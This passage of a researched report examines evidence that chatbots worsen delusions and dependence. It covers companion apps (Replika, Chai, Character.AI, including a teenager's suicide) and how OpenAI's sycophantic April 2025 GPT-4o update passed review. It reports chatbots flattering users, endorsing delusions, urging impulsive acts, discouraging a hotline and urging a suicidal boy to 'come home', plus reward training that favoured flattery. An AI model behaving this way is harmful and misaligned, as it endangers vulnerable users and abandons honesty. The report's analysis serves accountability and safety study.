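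The accounts also don't establish that most of these people were healthy beforehand. Only 32% mention an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but the form for relatives and friends had no question about this. Among people describing their own case, 55% had a diagnosis. The raters judged that 83 accounts described the start of a new mental illness, but they often disagreed about this, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.35.

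### Does ChatGPT make people lonely or dependent?

Dependence comes in degrees, so researchers can study it in ordinary users with questionnaires. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab did this in two linked studies published in early 2025, before most of the press coverage of chatbot delusions.

The larger study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), surveyed people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, in which they talk with the chatbot aloud. The November 2024 survey received 4,076 responses, 1,743 from very heavy users and the rest from a random selection of users. Heavy users were slightly more likely to regard ChatGPT as a friend, but this was a minority view in both groups. People could ignore the survey, so those who answered may not be typical.

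The researchers also ran automated classifiers over the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users to detect signs such as seeking support or expressing affection. Most users rarely or never showed a given sign. The top tenth showed it regularly, and a few people showed it in more than half of their conversations. Product teams normally look at averages over all users, which would hide this small group.

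In the other study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers asked participants to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 people completed the trial. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a version of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice, or an "engaging" voice with a warmer and more expressive personality) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal, or any topic they liked). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

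The differences between versions of ChatGPT were small. After the researchers adjusted for time spent, users of the engaging voice scored about 0.1 lower than text users on a five-point scale of dependence and were very slightly less lonely. People assigned personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics. These comparisons are not purely experimental, because the version also affected how long people talked, and adjusting for something the experiment changed can bias the result.

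The effect on time spent is easier to interpret. People used the text version for an average of 4.4 minutes a day, the neutral voice for 5.6 and the engaging voice for 6.2. Speaking and typing take different amounts of time, so it is fairer to compare the two voices. People spent about 11% more time with the engaging voice, which had the warmer personality. A developer's choice of personality can therefore influence how much people talk to a chatbot.

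Participants chose how much time to spend with ChatGPT, so the study can't establish whether heavier use does harm. Those who spent more time finished the month lonelier, more dependent and with less contact with other people. This correlation is the finding that people quote most often. Fang and colleagues accounted for how lonely and dependent participants were at the beginning, which removes part of the problem. But someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more for that reason.

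On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month and spent less time with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. Of the 2,539 people recruited, only 39% finished, and those who dropped out may have had different experiences. The trial also provides little evidence about extreme use, because its heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day, far less than people who talk with a chatbot for hours.

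### What clinicians have recorded

Medical records are better evidence of serious illness, because a professional has met the patient. The Danish review of case notes covered nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found possible harm from chatbots in 38, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. That is about 0.07%. The researchers searched the notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and misspellings, then read the results. Delusions were the most common problem, affecting 11 of the 38.

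An American study found a lower rate with a stricter definition. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI, which left 73. Chatbot use had apparently made the psychosis worse in 28 of them, or 0.013% of all the patients. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used chatbots for ordinary things such as finding recipes.

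Of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 ordinary users. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. Another possible explanation is that clinicians ask new patients more questions about the preceding weeks. Sixteen of the 28 had already been in a psychiatric hospital, and 25 had taken psychiatric medication. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

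Both studies probably missed many cases. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish research, calls its cases "the tip of the iceberg". Clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots, patients may not have brought them up, and neither study included people who never saw a psychiatrist.

These rates are hard to compare with OpenAI's estimate that 0.01% of messages from the general public show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% converges with that estimate, but the similarity is a coincidence, because their figure is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, not a share of messages.

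### Evidence of benefit

Many people say that chatbots help them. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* reports that 19.2% of the adolescents and young adults surveyed had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of these, 25% found the advice very helpful and 67% somewhat helpful. About 63% had told nobody they used a chatbot this way, which is another reason to think medical records miss both good and bad experiences.

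Satisfaction is weak evidence, however, because people also prefer sycophantic answers and may be pleased with advice that is bad for them. Moore and colleagues cite more convincing evidence from a randomised trial in which American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders used a generative AI therapy chatbot. Their symptoms improved significantly compared with those of people on a waiting list. This suggests that a chatbot can be better than no treatment, at least if it was built for therapy. It doesn't establish that ChatGPT has the same effect, or that a chatbot is as good as a therapist. Østergaard says he is unimpressed by the trials so far.

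Clinicians have seen both benefits and harms. The Danish researchers found 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their illness or feel less lonely, compared with 38 with possible harm. According to the summary in *Psychiatrists Increasingly Navigating How To Treat Problems Caused By AI Chatbots*, more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described their experiences to The New York Times. Many mentioned benefits, and more than 30 described emergencies such as psychosis or suicidal thoughts.

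A chatbot could help most of the people who confide in it and still gravely harm a few. Neither an average improvement in mood nor a collection of tragic cases would show both effects. To weigh the benefits against the harms, a study would have to follow one large group of users and record both.

### What can we say about cause?

Illness can lead to chatbot use as well as result from it. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) surveyed 952 Americans aged 18 to 25 and screened them by questionnaire for possible early symptoms of psychosis. Those with such symptoms were no more likely than the others to have tried generative AI. But among people who had tried it, 22% of those with possible symptoms used it several times a day, compared with 10% of the others, and 46% regarded it as a therapist,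 compared with 22% of the others.

The higher-risk group also reported more troubling experiences. For example, 17% agreed that AI gave them facts about how others were working to harm them, compared with 3% of the lower-risk group. AI may have strengthened these suspicions, but a suspicious person is also more likely to ask a chatbot about enemies and to read a threat into its reply. Because Buck and Maheux questioned everyone only once, they can't tell which came first.

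The timing of the cases is evidence, though not decisive, that the chatbots contributed to the harm. In most of the dated accounts in Morrin and colleagues' study, the harm began between April and September 2025. OpenAI released an update in April that made GPT-4o unusually flattering, and it also gave ChatGPT memory across chats that month. Vanderbilt clinicians documented 24 of their 28 cases after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. But the number of users was growing throughout, and press coverage made patients and doctors more likely to suspect a chatbot. The Human Line Project's form only opened in August 2025, so it would attract many reports of recent events.

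The hardest question is what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a woman who had never been psychotic but was short of sleep, took prescribed stimulants and was prone to magical thinking. ChatGPT told her that a "full consciousness download" of her brother was impossible, but other replies mirrored her delusions. The article raises the possibility that such people would have become ill anyway, and that the chatbot brought the illness on sooner or made it worse.

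Chatbots would still do serious harm if they only made psychotic episodes start earlier or last longer. Someone can lose a job or a marriage because an episode comes a year early or lasts three months longer. This harm would not show up in a simple count of how many people ever become psychotic.

The case that chatbots sometimes worsen delusions is fairly strong. The logs contain replies that endorse and extend people's delusions, clinicians judged that chatbots had amplified particular patients' symptoms, and experiments show that agreeable replies make people more confident in false beliefs. This is not scientific proof, and *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of language models, fairly concludes that the evidence so far cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. The evidence that chatbots make healthy people psychotic is much weaker because it rests on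 a few cases with incomplete histories. For dependence, the trial shows that design affects how long people talk to a chatbot, but not that longer use makes them lonelier. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many people would have been better off without a chatbot.

Developers could do much to answer this question. OpenAI, for example, could follow the groups in its A/B tests for months and compare how often users in each show signs of delusion, suicidal planning or dependence. This could measure how much more one version harms people than another. Phang and colleagues argue that users should be told about experiments on their emotional well-being and should choose whether to take part. The need for consent is a good reason not to give people a version that the company suspects is harmful, but a weaker reason not to check on the users of versions it is testing anyway.

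## What happened with companion apps?

Companion apps made money from emotional attachment years before ChatGPT existed, and OpenAI first saw the consequences while supplying one of them. In 2020 it let outside developers build products with its language model GPT-3, and one of those developers was Luka, which makes Replika. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *using GPT-3?*, cites Replika's founder as saying that GPT-3 wrote about one in five of the app's replies.

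Replika boomed during the pandemic. Its former head of AI told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that many users fell in love with their companions and that sexual conversations were common. OpenAI's safety and policy researchers looked into this more closely. In Gretchen Krueger's tests, the model's disturbing answers about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts included detailed guidance. OpenAI had not trained the model to provide therapy, and Krueger worried that people were trusting it when they were most vulnerable.

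Staff argued in memos and on Slack about companionship and emotional manipulation. Krueger and some others thought it was risky to let Replika use the model. Their opponents answered that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted.

That answer deserves some weight. One of the women in New York Magazine's *The Man of Your Dreams* used her AI boyfriend to cope with a verbally abusive human one, and another's husband was dying of multiple sclerosis. It isn't obvious that a software supplier should overrule them. Zhang, Li and Meng (2024) also cite evidence that companion chatbots can make people more resilient and reduce suicidal thoughts. Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, still defends the app in similar terms. In an interview with MindSite News, *AI Can't Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One* (2026), she compares the technology to a knife, which people can use to kill somebody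 or to make a salad for a friend.

But a chatbot, unlike a knife, can learn what brings its user back. Krueger objected to training chatbots "to engage with people and keep them coming back", and users' free choice is a weaker defence when the product influences what they choose. Laestadius and colleagues (2022), in *Too human and not human enough*, found that some Replika users felt the chatbot had needs and emotions that they had to look after. These users may keep using the app out of duty.

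### A rule for other people's products

Replika and OpenAI eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for "adult content". Its restrictions apparently covered more than sexual content, since a developer on the same forum complained that he couldn't build a companionship chatbot.

OpenAI no longer supplied the app that worried its researchers, and it had a rule to apply to the next one. Enforcing the rule meant checking what developers built, which is ordinary trust and safety work. It did not require studying how people become attached to a chatbot or when that attachment starts to harm them.

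The rule also applied only to OpenAI's customers. When the company released its own app, ChatGPT, in November 2022, no team took over the question that had come up with Replika. OpenAI did not study its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT until autumn 2024, four years after the debate.

The episode is good evidence that no team had the job of preventing the harm. The company ended up with roughly the restriction that the worried researchers would have wanted, so nobody had simply overruled them in 2021. But their knowledge went into a policy for outsiders, where it was of little use once OpenAI had its own chatbot.

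Replika's users gained little from the break. Luka switched to its own language model, and the app had more than 10 million users by 2022.

### Replika withdraws the romance

One Replika user told New York Magazine that people come with baggage, "but a robot has no bad updates". In February 2023, a bad update stopped Replika's companions from taking part in erotic chat. Around the same time, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, Replika's maker, to stop using Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people.

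People who had paid for a romantic partner found that it now turned them down or changed the subject. Many described the experience as a rejection or a bereavement, and moderators of the main Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention services. In March the company restored erotic chat for users who had joined before February.

The remedy hurt some of the people it was meant to protect, as banning a distressed user's account can. Companies therefore have reason to withdraw such features slowly, and to find out first how dependent users have become. OpenAI saw the same reaction in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model and some users felt they had lost a friend.

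### The death in Belgium

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported the suicide of a man in his thirties, a father of two it called Pierre. He had become intensely anxious about climate change and had spent six weeks confiding in Eliza, a character on the companion app Chai. In messages his widow showed the newspaper, the chatbot acted like a jealous lover and played along when he offered to sacrifice himself if it would save the planet. His widow believed he would still be alive without these conversations. One family's account and some of the messages, the only public evidence, can't establish that she was right.

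The case does show the limits of OpenAI's rule. Chai had built its chatbot on GPT-J, a model that anyone could download for free, so it didn't need a supplier's permission. One of Chai's founders was unusually frank about who was responsible, telling Vice that it would be wrong to blame the underlying model because Chai itself had made the chatbot more emotional, fun and engaging. After the death, the company added a notice that appeared when users raised dangerous subjects.

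### Character.AI

The founders of Character.AI, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the De Freitas who studied chatbots' farewells), had worked on chatbots at Google. They wanted Google to release one, but it refused, reportedly because the chatbot didn't meet its standards for safety and fairness. According to *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (Garcia, 2024), they left in November 2021 to start their own company. They launched Character.AI in September 2022. If the reports are right, Google had a check that could stop a release, and it worked, but it couldn't keep the founders from leaving and releasing a chatbot elsewhere.

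Character.AI advertised "AIs that feel alive". Its users talk with characters such as a teacher, a therapist or the heroine of a television series. The role-play can go on for weeks or months, and the company keeps every exchange (TechSpot, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, 2026).

Character.ai's chief executive, Colin Adams, swore in a court declaration that active users spent about 120 minutes a day on the platform on average (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*). That is more than four times the daily average of the heaviest user in the month-long ChatGPT trial.

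### Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer III, a boy in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023. He became attached to a character named after Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and the conversations turned romantic and sexual. According to a lawsuit his mother, Megan Garcia, later brought, he grew isolated, slept badly and lost interest in school. ABA Journal's *Her teenage son killed himself after talking to a chatbot* reports that when she repeatedly took away his phone, he logged in on her work computer and her Kindle. He paid for the subscription with his snack money.

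He also told the chatbot that he was thinking about suicide. On 28 February 2024 he asked it what it would say if he could "come home" to it right then, and it urged him to do so. He died minutes later, aged 14.

The adults around Sewell could tell that he was getting worse, but they had no view of his conversations with the chatbot. Character.AI stored them but, according to *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025), had no mechanism for alerting an adult. A parent who knew about the suicidal messages would have had reason to do much more than take away a phone.

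Most of this account comes from the family's side. Character.AI and Google settled the case in January 2026, after a judge had let much of it proceed, so no jury weighed the evidence. Google has said it had no part in developing Character.AI's products.

### What the filters could catch

Character.AI banned pornography and the promotion of self-harm, and its filters blocked enough sexual content to annoy many adult users. But the filters still let sexual role-play through to Sewell. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law allege that when he expressed suicidal thoughts, the system activated no meaningful safeguard and the chatbot repeatedly returned to the subject.

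A simple filter could have caught those messages, because he discussed suicide openly. Replika was already sending suicidal users a link to a prevention hotline when researchers surveyed some of its users in 2021, and it still does, according to 404 Media. Character.AI announced a similar pop-up in October 2024, as Garcia's suit became public. It also said it had hired a head of trust and safety within the previous six months, which was after Sewell's death.

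The last exchange was much harder to catch because "come home" is harmless in almost every conversation. Its meaning here depended on months of role-play and on what Sewell had already said about dying. A filter that checks one message at a time will always miss this, but a system that kept track of the earlier suicidal messages and applied more caution to everything after them might have caught it.

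Reviewing characters by their descriptions didn't work well either. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that soon after the lawsuit, reporters at Futurism found many characters devoted to suicide. The profiles often advertised skill in "suicide prevention", but in conversation the characters romanticised suicide. One took offence when the reporters said they wanted human help, and discouraged them from contacting a hotline. A moderator who read only the profile might have mistaken such a character for a useful service.

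The company eventually had a way to track individual users. The data it put up for sale in 2026 included risk scores for users it had flagged, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). There is no public information on what the scores measured, when they began or whether anybody acted on them. If the scores covered suicidal users, they would weaken any defence that the company could see only separate messages.

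### From filtering teenagers' chats to ending them

Character.AI's first measures for teenagers let them continue their relationships with its characters. In late 2024 it introduced a more restricted model for under-18s and a reminder after an hour of use. In March 2025 it began offering parents a weekly summary of how long their child spent on the app and which characters they talked to, but not what was said.

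These measures depended on knowing which users were children. By March 2025, people had created more than 21.6 million American accounts and had given an age under 18 for more than 2.1 million of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company therefore knew that minors held about a tenth of its American accounts. The true share was probably higher, because for years the company had no adequate way to check the ages people gave.

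In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s. It first limited them to two hours a day, equal to the average it later reported for all active users, and reduced their access over the following weeks. Its earlier measures had tried to remove dangerous content from conversations, but now the company was treating long, open-ended conversation itself as the danger.

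State attorneys general told the bankruptcy court in October 2026 that the measure covered only minors the company correctly identified, that users could get around it, and that it didn't extend to a feature called Stories. It was also voluntary, so the company or a buyer could reverse it.

### Bankruptcy and the sale of the chats

Character.AI, which investors had valued at $1 billion in 2023, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that, by the company's own account, the business was unsustainable even without its legal costs.

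Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, or about $7 million a month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. Adams reported 12 million monthly users, so the company spent about 58 cents per user per month on computing and took in at most 44 cents.

Based on these figures, companion companies do not necessarily profit from every extra hour of use. Long conversations cost Character.AI money, and subscribers paid the same fee however long they talked. But in mid-2025 the company introduced advertising, which generally earns more the longer people stay, and by August 2026 advertising brought in nearly half of its revenue. The struggling company had become more reliant on the time people spent in its app while regulators were pressing it to protect them.

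Its users and their conversations were among its most valuable remaining assets. On 23 November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the planned sale. The chats included sexual conversations and confessions to "therapist" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, all linked to profiles and internet addresses. The company had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money. Under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have to follow that policy or delete data when users asked.

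A company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition made the opening bid of $10 million. Its owners had registered it one day before Character.AI selected it, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026). Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made disclosure a condition of approving the bid. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) identifies the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

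Smirks and Pangs won the December auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other payment. The cash portion was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney separately bid $20 million for assets that included a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

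According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will continue to run the platform but won't receive accounts or data of users under 18. This meets part of the states' objection, but it doesn't help children whom the company wrongly recorded as adults. It also leaves unclear what happens to chats that a user wrote at 15 if that user has since turned 18.

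The sale could also separate the platform from the people who know how its safeguards work. Disney has said it will hire most of the workforce. Under the opening bid, Smirks and Pangs had to take on only one employee, Character.AI's top lawyer.

### Selling companionship and sliding into it

The harms at Character.AI fit better with the view that the company put growth first than with the view that responsibility fell between departments. A user's bond with a character was the main thing the company offered, so attachment was every team's concern. The company also lacked a known safeguard and hired a head of trust and safety late. Shazeer had said his aim was to "build this thing and launch as fast as we can".

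OpenAI arrived at companionship more gradually. Over several years, its Model Behavior team made ChatGPT, which had sounded cautious and robotic, sound like a warm friend. In 2024, outside testers of its new voice mode told the chatbot "I'll miss you" when testing ended, and the mode prompted OpenAI's first study of users' emotional well-being. OpenAI could take each of these steps without deciding to enter the companion business, so there was no obvious moment to ask for the protections that such a business needs. Yet 1.2 million people a week showed possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT, a number equal to a tenth of Character.AI's monthly audience.

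A laboratory can correct the problem more easily than a companion app can. It can make its chatbot less affectionate and still sell help with coding and homework, whereas Replika took away what some customers were paying for. But a laboratory may still decide against this change. In October 2025, after users complained that the safer ChatGPT was cold, Sam Altman announced that it could be more of a friend again and that adults would be able to have erotic conversations with it, which would lift the ban that dated from the Replika dispute. OpenAI said it would ask a new council of outside experts how erotica might affect users' well-being.

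## How did a flattering version of ChatGPT pass review in April 2025?

Many small changes over several years made ChatGPT more of a companion, and outsiders can follow one of them closely. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, flatter users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. In a post-mortem on 2 May, OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, later reported what staff had noticed before the release.

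Users began posting examples straight away. ChatGPT told one of them that a café selling soggy cereal had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects more worrying reports. In one, a user said they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. OpenAI acknowledged that, as well as flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

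### A new reward signal

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch. For each update, engineers test many small changes to the training separately, combine the promising ones in a single model and test that model. The April update combined changes to memory, fresher data and a new way of using feedback. The feedback change included an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies.

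Users' ratings of ChatGPT's replies are useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also give a thumbs-up to replies that make them feel good. In a podcast by OpenAI (2025), the company's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said it had trained the model to prefer responses that would earn more thumbs-up. He added that the risk of sycophancy "may be obvious in retrospect".

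According to OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company has not published the weights it gave the signals, but an invented example shows how testing each change separately can miss such a problem. Suppose an honest reply to a bad business plan scores 5 points more than a flattering one. The thumbs signal cuts that lead by 3 points, and so does one of the other changes. With either change alone, the honest reply still leads by 2 points, so training favours honesty. With both, the flattering reply leads by 1 point, so training makes flattery more common.

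The new signal was probably less of a break with the past than the post-mortem suggests. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, took the post-mortem to mean that the company had used thumbs data as a reward for the first time. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, describes these ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that researchers also trained updates to GPT-4o on users' choices between millions of pairs of slightly different answers. People inside the company credited the model with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. If OpenAI had already been training GPT-4o to please people, the April update only pushed it further in the same direction.

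Along with training, the system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that the developer places before the conversation, may have contributed to the flattery. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, said that the update launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) describes two versions of the prompt that a well-known hacker claimed to have extracted. The earlier version told ChatGPT to match the user's "vibe" and tone, while the replacement told it to be direct and avoid flattery. OpenAI's post-mortem mentions the system prompt only as part of the fix.

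### What the tests measured

Engineers made many candidate versions of the April update and narrowed them down to the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. The offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, including those of the model's behaviour. But none of the tests OpenAI required for release tracked sycophancy.

This was a strange omission, because OpenAI's Model Spec already told ChatGPT not to be sycophantic. It said that a user who asks for criticism of their work should get a firm sounding board, not "a sponge that doles out praise". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman it was concerning that OpenAI had trained and released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted. OpenAI also would not have had to invent a test from scratch. Georgetown Law lists two public sets of test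 questions on sycophancy, one from Anthropic.

A model that failed the safety evaluations could not be released, but OpenAI has admitted that these blocking tests dealt mostly with malicious users. A model could therefore pass them and still tell someone with a theory of the universe that they were a genius. The company also tested answers about suicide and health, but a grandiose theory needn't involve either subject. OpenAI reserved red teaming for the most capable new models and for risky new kinds of product. It regarded this update as fairly subtle, so it may well have skipped red teaming, though it has not said so.

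OpenAI also admitted that it had research under way on emotional reliance and on mirroring, in which a chatbot imitates the user's manner and mood, but had not made this work part of the release process. The month before the update, its safety researchers and the MIT Media Lab had published a study finding that the heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers wanted ChatGPT to suggest a break to people in very long sessions, but weren't sure how hard to press the product team. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea lapsed for months.

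Those colleagues had a point, since the finding was only a correlation. But a reminder to take a break is easy to add and remove, so the company didn't need strong proof before trying one. The episode also suggests that the researchers had to persuade the product team informally, without a release rule to support them.

### What users liked

OpenAI A/B tested the remaining candidates with small groups of users. A version that staff came to call HH was the clear winner. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that test users preferred its replies and were more likely to return every day.

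The public then complained about a model that the test users had liked. One plausible explanation, from a comment quoted by Fortune, is that a flattering reply probably wins when someone compares two replies side by side, but people get sick of flattery when they meet it everywhere. OpenAI similarly said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

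The A/B test may also have correctly measured what most people liked. Chen said that only a small fraction of power users had flagged the problem and that many ordinary users hadn't noticed it. He offered this as evidence that the company had caught the problem early. But if most people didn't mind HH, it might have passed a larger or longer test too. OpenAI needed to find out whether the replies were good for people, which ratings and return visits could not measure.

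Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, defended the company's incentives on the same podcast. He said OpenAI does not try to maximise the time people spend on ChatGPT, and cares about long-term retention because someone who returns after three months must be getting something of value. Retention is a better measure than minutes of use, and would help detect some flattery that people tire of. But it would miss a lasting delusion, because a user who is still deluded and still talking to ChatGPT after three months counts as a success.

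### Model Behavior's warning

Before HH could go to all users, the Model Behavior team tried it in a "vibe check". A member of the team told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the problem of sycophancy.

OpenAI's account is milder. According to its post-mortem, the company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but nobody explicitly flagged it in hands-on testing. Some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour felt "slightly" off. Both accounts could be accurate if staff discussed sycophancy on Slack but wrote something vaguer in their formal feedback. A report that a model feels slightly off gives a manager much less reason to stop a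 release than a report that it validates whatever users tell it. Neither account identifies who read the Slack channel.

OpenAI said it then had to decide whether to hold back the update, which had good evaluations and A/B results, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched HH because the people who had tried it liked it, and a week later called this the wrong decision. Turley oversaw the update, but OpenAI has not said publicly who gave the final approval. Georgetown Law still listed this as an open question in July 2025.

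OpenAI had previously chosen an update because people preferred it. In August 2024, it announced in its release notes that it had changed GPT-4o in a way users tended to prefer. It said it would like to tell them exactly how the responses differed but was still researching how to measure and describe such changes. In the note for 25 April 2025, OpenAI announced "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations towards productive outcomes. This may be a favourable description of the eagerness that had bothered the Model Behavior team. Sam Altman announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality.

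### The return to GG

On 25 April a user complained on X that ChatGPT had been "feeling very yes-man like lately". By the end of the day Altman had agreed and said he would fix it, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025). OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the flattery, and on Monday it began replacing HH with the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

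On the same Monday, the teams working on ChatGPT met in a makeshift war room in San Francisco. They concluded that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. Their main lesson was that the company urgently needed tests for sycophancy. Staff had already begun to develop them.

OpenAI rolled back to an update from late March, which staff called GG. It told the public that GG's responses were "more balanced", and they probably were compared with HH's. But in his post that Sunday, quoted by Willison, Altman had said that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made the personality too sycophantic and annoying, and GG was the update before HH. Al-Sibai writes in *Sam Altman Admits That New OpenAI Updates Made ChatGPT's Personality Insufferable* that Altman's post followed weeks of complaints, and HH had not been out long enough to cause them all. To Vima also reports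 that the model remained sycophantic after the rollback.

OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose that version's gains over earlier ones in mathematics, science and coding. The previous update in its release notes was dated 29 January. Returning to that version would have undone two months of improvements, and OpenAI had no release test that could show whether the January version was any less sycophantic.

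GG probably matters more than HH for understanding the harms. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, but HH was available for only about five days, which is too short to account for delusions that developed over months. GG was the default for four weeks before HH and again after it, and OpenAI did not replace GPT-4o as the default model until August.

### A missing test or an overruled warning?

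The decision to launch HH looks like a clear case of a company overruling a warning. Staff whose job was to judge ChatGPT's personality objected to this version, but the company released it because users had liked it. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treats this as the worst part of the story and argues that when experts sense a problem they can't explain, the company should at least find out why before it launches.

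Georgetown Law describes the update as part of a wider retreat from safety work. It cites a Financial Times report from earlier in April that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing, and notes that the company had just removed mass manipulation from the risks it assessed before release. This makes it more believable that OpenAI was putting speed first, but it doesn't explain how HH passed. The tests the company did run gave good results, and more time for the same tests would probably have produced more good results.

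The lack of a sycophancy test therefore partly explains the release. The Model Behavior team had only an impression to set against charts of user preference and daily return, and a sycophancy score would have been harder to dismiss. But a score might not have stopped the release, since OpenAI's measures of hallucination and deception usually didn't stop releases. To make a difference, the test would have needed a threshold that a model had to meet and someone with the authority to enforce it.

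The testers' recorded objections to HH were about its tone, its eagerness and its exaggerated praise. Neither account shows that anyone told the decision-makers before the launch that HH could endanger vulnerable people. Executives had been receiving strange emails since March from people who thought ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe, but there is no evidence that anyone connected these emails with HH. The evidence supports the claim that OpenAI overruled its experts on ChatGPT's personality, but not that it knowingly accepted a risk to users' mental health when it launched HH.

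The division of work did the most damage in this review. The Model Behavior staff who noticed HH's flattery were judging how a chatbot should sound, while the researchers studying how attachment affects people had no formal part in the release. If the two groups had reviewed HH together, the complaint about flattery could have become a safety concern. The company might have launched HH anyway, but it would have had to reject a more serious warning.

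The return to GG is better evidence that OpenAI put other goals first. By then everyone at the company knew about the flattery, and Altman had publicly criticized more than one update. Still, GG was ready to use and less extreme than HH, and going back to it addressed the loudest complaints. A company in a hurry could choose it without deciding that better coding justified harm to some users' mental health. Keeping GPT-4o as the default for three more months is harder to excuse.

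### What OpenAI promised

In its post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch. It said it would do so on the basis of testers' impressions or imperfect measurements, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to:

- add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, and improve its other tests of whether models follow the Model Spec
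- give more weight to hands-on testing
- sometimes let volunteers try an "alpha" version before release
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

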